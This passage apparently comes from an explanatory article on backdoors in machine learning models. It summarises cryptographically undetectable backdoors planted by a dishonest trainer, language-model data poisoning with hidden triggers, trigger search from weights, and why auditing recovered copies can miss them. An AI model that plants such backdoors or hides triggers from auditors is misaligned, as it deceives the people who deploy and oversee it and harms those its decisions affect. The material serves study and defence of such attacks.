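Formal verification can't make up for what the recovery missed. If the recovered copy doesn't reproduce the original network's misbehaviour on a trigger, an auditor could correctly prove that the copy never misbehaves. But the proof wouldn't apply to the original network, because the copy's error on the trigger is as large as the misbehaviour.

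### Backdoors that even the weights don't reveal

A dishonest developer could also hide a trigger on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan by slightly changing their application. The paper proves that any classifier can be backdoored this way, and that people who can only query the backdoored version have no efficient way to find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, a standard assumption in cryptography.

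Recovering weights from a model's answers can miss a backdoor. If every answer an outsider receives is the one the honest classifier would have given, the recovery will produce a copy of the honest classifier, without the backdoor. An auditor who received the actual weights might still notice it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that someone with all the weights and the training data cannot detect. These narrower results cover two types of network whose hidden layer is random, one of them a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, and they require the company to control the random numbers used in training. They also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. Nobody has shown that such backdoors are possible with every ordinary training method.

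A valid proof that no small change to a particular application would reverse the classifier's decision holds regardless of who trained the classifier. But a fast program that could reliably produce such proofs for honestly trained classifiers would also distinguish them from backdoored ones. If the theorem's assumptions are right, no such program can exist for the networks it covers.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The bank could require the company to prove that it followed an agreed training procedure with properly random numbers. The bank could also add noise to each application before classifying it, though this works only if the bank knows roughly how large the backdoor's changes to an application are.

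*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) later showed that the threat is limited when attackers can influence training only through the labels of some examples. The model then has to learn the trigger rule from those labels, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it in the same way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on all 16 numbers, both sets of models performed at chance.

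The result doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or control the random numbers, as in the bank example. It also assumes the defender has examples that set off the trigger, which an auditor may not have.

Weights can help find such examples. Kaneko used an existing method that searches for likely triggers using a model's weights, then checked how the model responded to them. This worked as well as having correctly labelled examples from the start when the trigger was one or two strings, but most runs failed when ten strings had to appear together. An auditor could try the same search on a recovered copy, but the search would find the trigger only if the recovery had already captured it.
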